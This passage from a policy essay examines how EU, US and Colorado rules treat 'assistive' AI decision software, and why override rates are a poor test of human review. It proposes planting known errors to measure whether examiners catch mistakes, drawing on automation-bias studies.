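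The two standards differ more in what counts as proof. The stricter one mentions a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output, which is strong evidence because nobody can adjust it afterwards. Crenshaw reports that the October draft adopted the looser one, which would accept evidence that the decision-maker reviewed substantial other information, understood it and had authority to decide. An examiner who found a claim evenly balanced and refused it because the program's output was "refuse" could still meet all three conditions.

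### Two exemptions for software that assists

Under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, a system on the list of high-risk uses escapes that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The article describes four kinds of system that can qualify:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
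- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

"Preparatory" is the easiest of these to stretch. A developer could remove the ranking from a recruitment program, have it pick out passages from each application for the recruiter to read, and call this preparation. But a program that always picked out gaps in employment would still influence whom the recruiter rejected. The Act limits this tactic by withholding the exemption from any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. Most programs that score applicants are therefore probably not exempt.

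The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasons before selling it. Authorities can check the assessment later, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This process has not been tested in practice, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

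US law has a similar exemption for software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes the colonoscopy systems described earlier. It must work with medical information and must support a health professional's decisions. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on it.

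Software that meets the conditions avoids FDA review, which gives developers a reason to show their evidence. That is better than giving them a reason to change a name. But the last condition concerns what clinicians could do, and a busy doctor may accept every recommendation without opening the explanation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recognised part of this problem, warning that people rely more on software when they have to act urgently. With language models, the reasons displayed also may not be the ones that produced the answer.

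### Evidence that a person decides

A person who decides needs the authority and time to disagree with the system, and evidence on which to base a disagreement. Colorado's act defines meaningful human review along these lines. The reviewer must be able to override the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) goes further by barring managers from steering the reviewer and requiring the deployer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The deployer must also record who reviewed the output, when, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer approved or overrode it.

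These rules apply to reviews that people request after a bad outcome, but an auditor could look for the same evidence in everyday decisions:

- **Authority.** What happened to examiners who disagreed with the program, and did a manager reverse their decisions?
- **Time.** How long was the file open, compared with the time it takes to read one?
- **Information.** Did the examiner see the invoices and photographs, or only the recommendation and a summary?

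Good answers show only that the examiner was able to decide. An auditor also needs to know whether the examiner did decide. How often the examiner overrode the program is a poor test of this on its own, although the August draft treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse half of all decisions, and a careful reviewer would reverse none if the decisions were all correct.

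### Why an override rate says little

Suppose an auditor finds that examiners overrode 1% of the program's recommendations. The rate depends on three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the examiner overrides, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the examiner overrides by mistake. The auditor knows only the result, which very different offices can produce:

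| Per 10,000 claims | Excellent program, careful examiner | Weaker program, inattentive examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,500 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 95 | 75 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 5 | 25 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 1,450 |

The careful examiner catches 95% of the program's errors and the inattentive one catches 5%. A tester can tell them apart by planting recommendations known to be wrong. If the tester plants 40 among 4,000 claims, the careful examiner should catch about 38 and the inattentive one about 2. Even allowing for chance, catching 38 implies a catch rate above 80%, and catching 2 implies one below 20%.

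Airports have used this method for years. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and security staff find out afterwards whether they missed one. In the claims office, the tester would have to stop any planted refusal from reaching a customer. The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, because a recommendation to refuse an obviously valid claim is too easy to spot. Past claims that the program got wrong would be a good source. The tester also has to count how often examiners override correct recommendations, since an examiner who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

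The tester can narrow down the cause of a low catch rate by giving the same claims to similar examiners without any recommendation. If they decide most of them correctly, the first group had enough information and skill, and probably lacked the time, attention or freedom to disagree. If they also get them wrong, the office needs better-trained examiners.

A variation would answer the Chamber's objection about correlation. The tester takes a set of past claims and randomly shows some examiners "pay" and others "refuse" on the same file:

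influence = share refused after "refuse" − share refused after "pay"

If examiners refuse 70% of claims when the program recommends refusal and 20% of the same claims when it recommends paying, the program's influence is 50 percentage points. This comparison measures causation directly, and it works even where nobody knows the right answer. That would have been useful in the SCHUFA case, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. It doesn't show whether the influence is good, since an examiner can follow a program closely because it is usually right.

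### Whether overseers catch errors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider can satisfy much of Article 14 with a good interface and instructions.

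Experiments give little reason to assume that overseers will catch most errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers made 12 of the suggested ratings wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did worse with it than without it.

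Overseers can also trust an AI too little. The radiologists in the knee MRI study rejected most of the AI's valid corrections. A certifier therefore can't assume that people trust AI too much or too little, and has to test how people in the actual office use it.

Better AI may make errors harder to catch because they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An examiner who sees one wrong recommendation a week may also stop looking, although examining a claim is not a visual search. A test with many planted errors will therefore probably overstate the share of real errors the examiner catches. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital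 would tolerate.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight they require. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes requiring government agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Shifting the burden of proof to the agency is sensible, since it wants to use the algorithm and is best placed to run the test.

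### Whether a label is good enough for a rule

Rules based on labels have advantages. A company can tell whether the rules will apply to a program before buying it, and a small firm doesn't need a statistician to do so. Regulators can sort thousands of products by reading their documents. A trial with people isn't worth the expense for a spelling checker or a tool that files documents, and exempting such tools lets regulators concentrate on riskier ones.

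These rules are weak because the company that benefits from the label usually chooses it. In New York, an employer that decides the law does not apply to it can avoid publishing an audit that would expose it to criticism. The label also gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person improves anything. An insurer could employ one examiner to approve 600 recommendations a day and describe the program as assistive. If a wrong refusal came to light, the insurer could blame the examiner who had signed it.

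California's test is better than a label alone because the company has to provide a trained reviewer with real authority. Colorado's presumption is also better than a label alone because it makes companies keep evidence of how people decided. The law firm Seyfarth points out that either of the two proposed standards could have this effect. Neither state requires anyone to check whether reviewers catch errors.

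A regulator could add that check and keep the advantages of labels. Companies would still claim the exemption on paper, and the regulator would plant errors at a few companies chosen at random. Examining 40 claims takes less than 11 hours, even at 16 minutes each. An office that caught only two of the 40 planted errors would lose its exemption, regardless of how its software was labelled.
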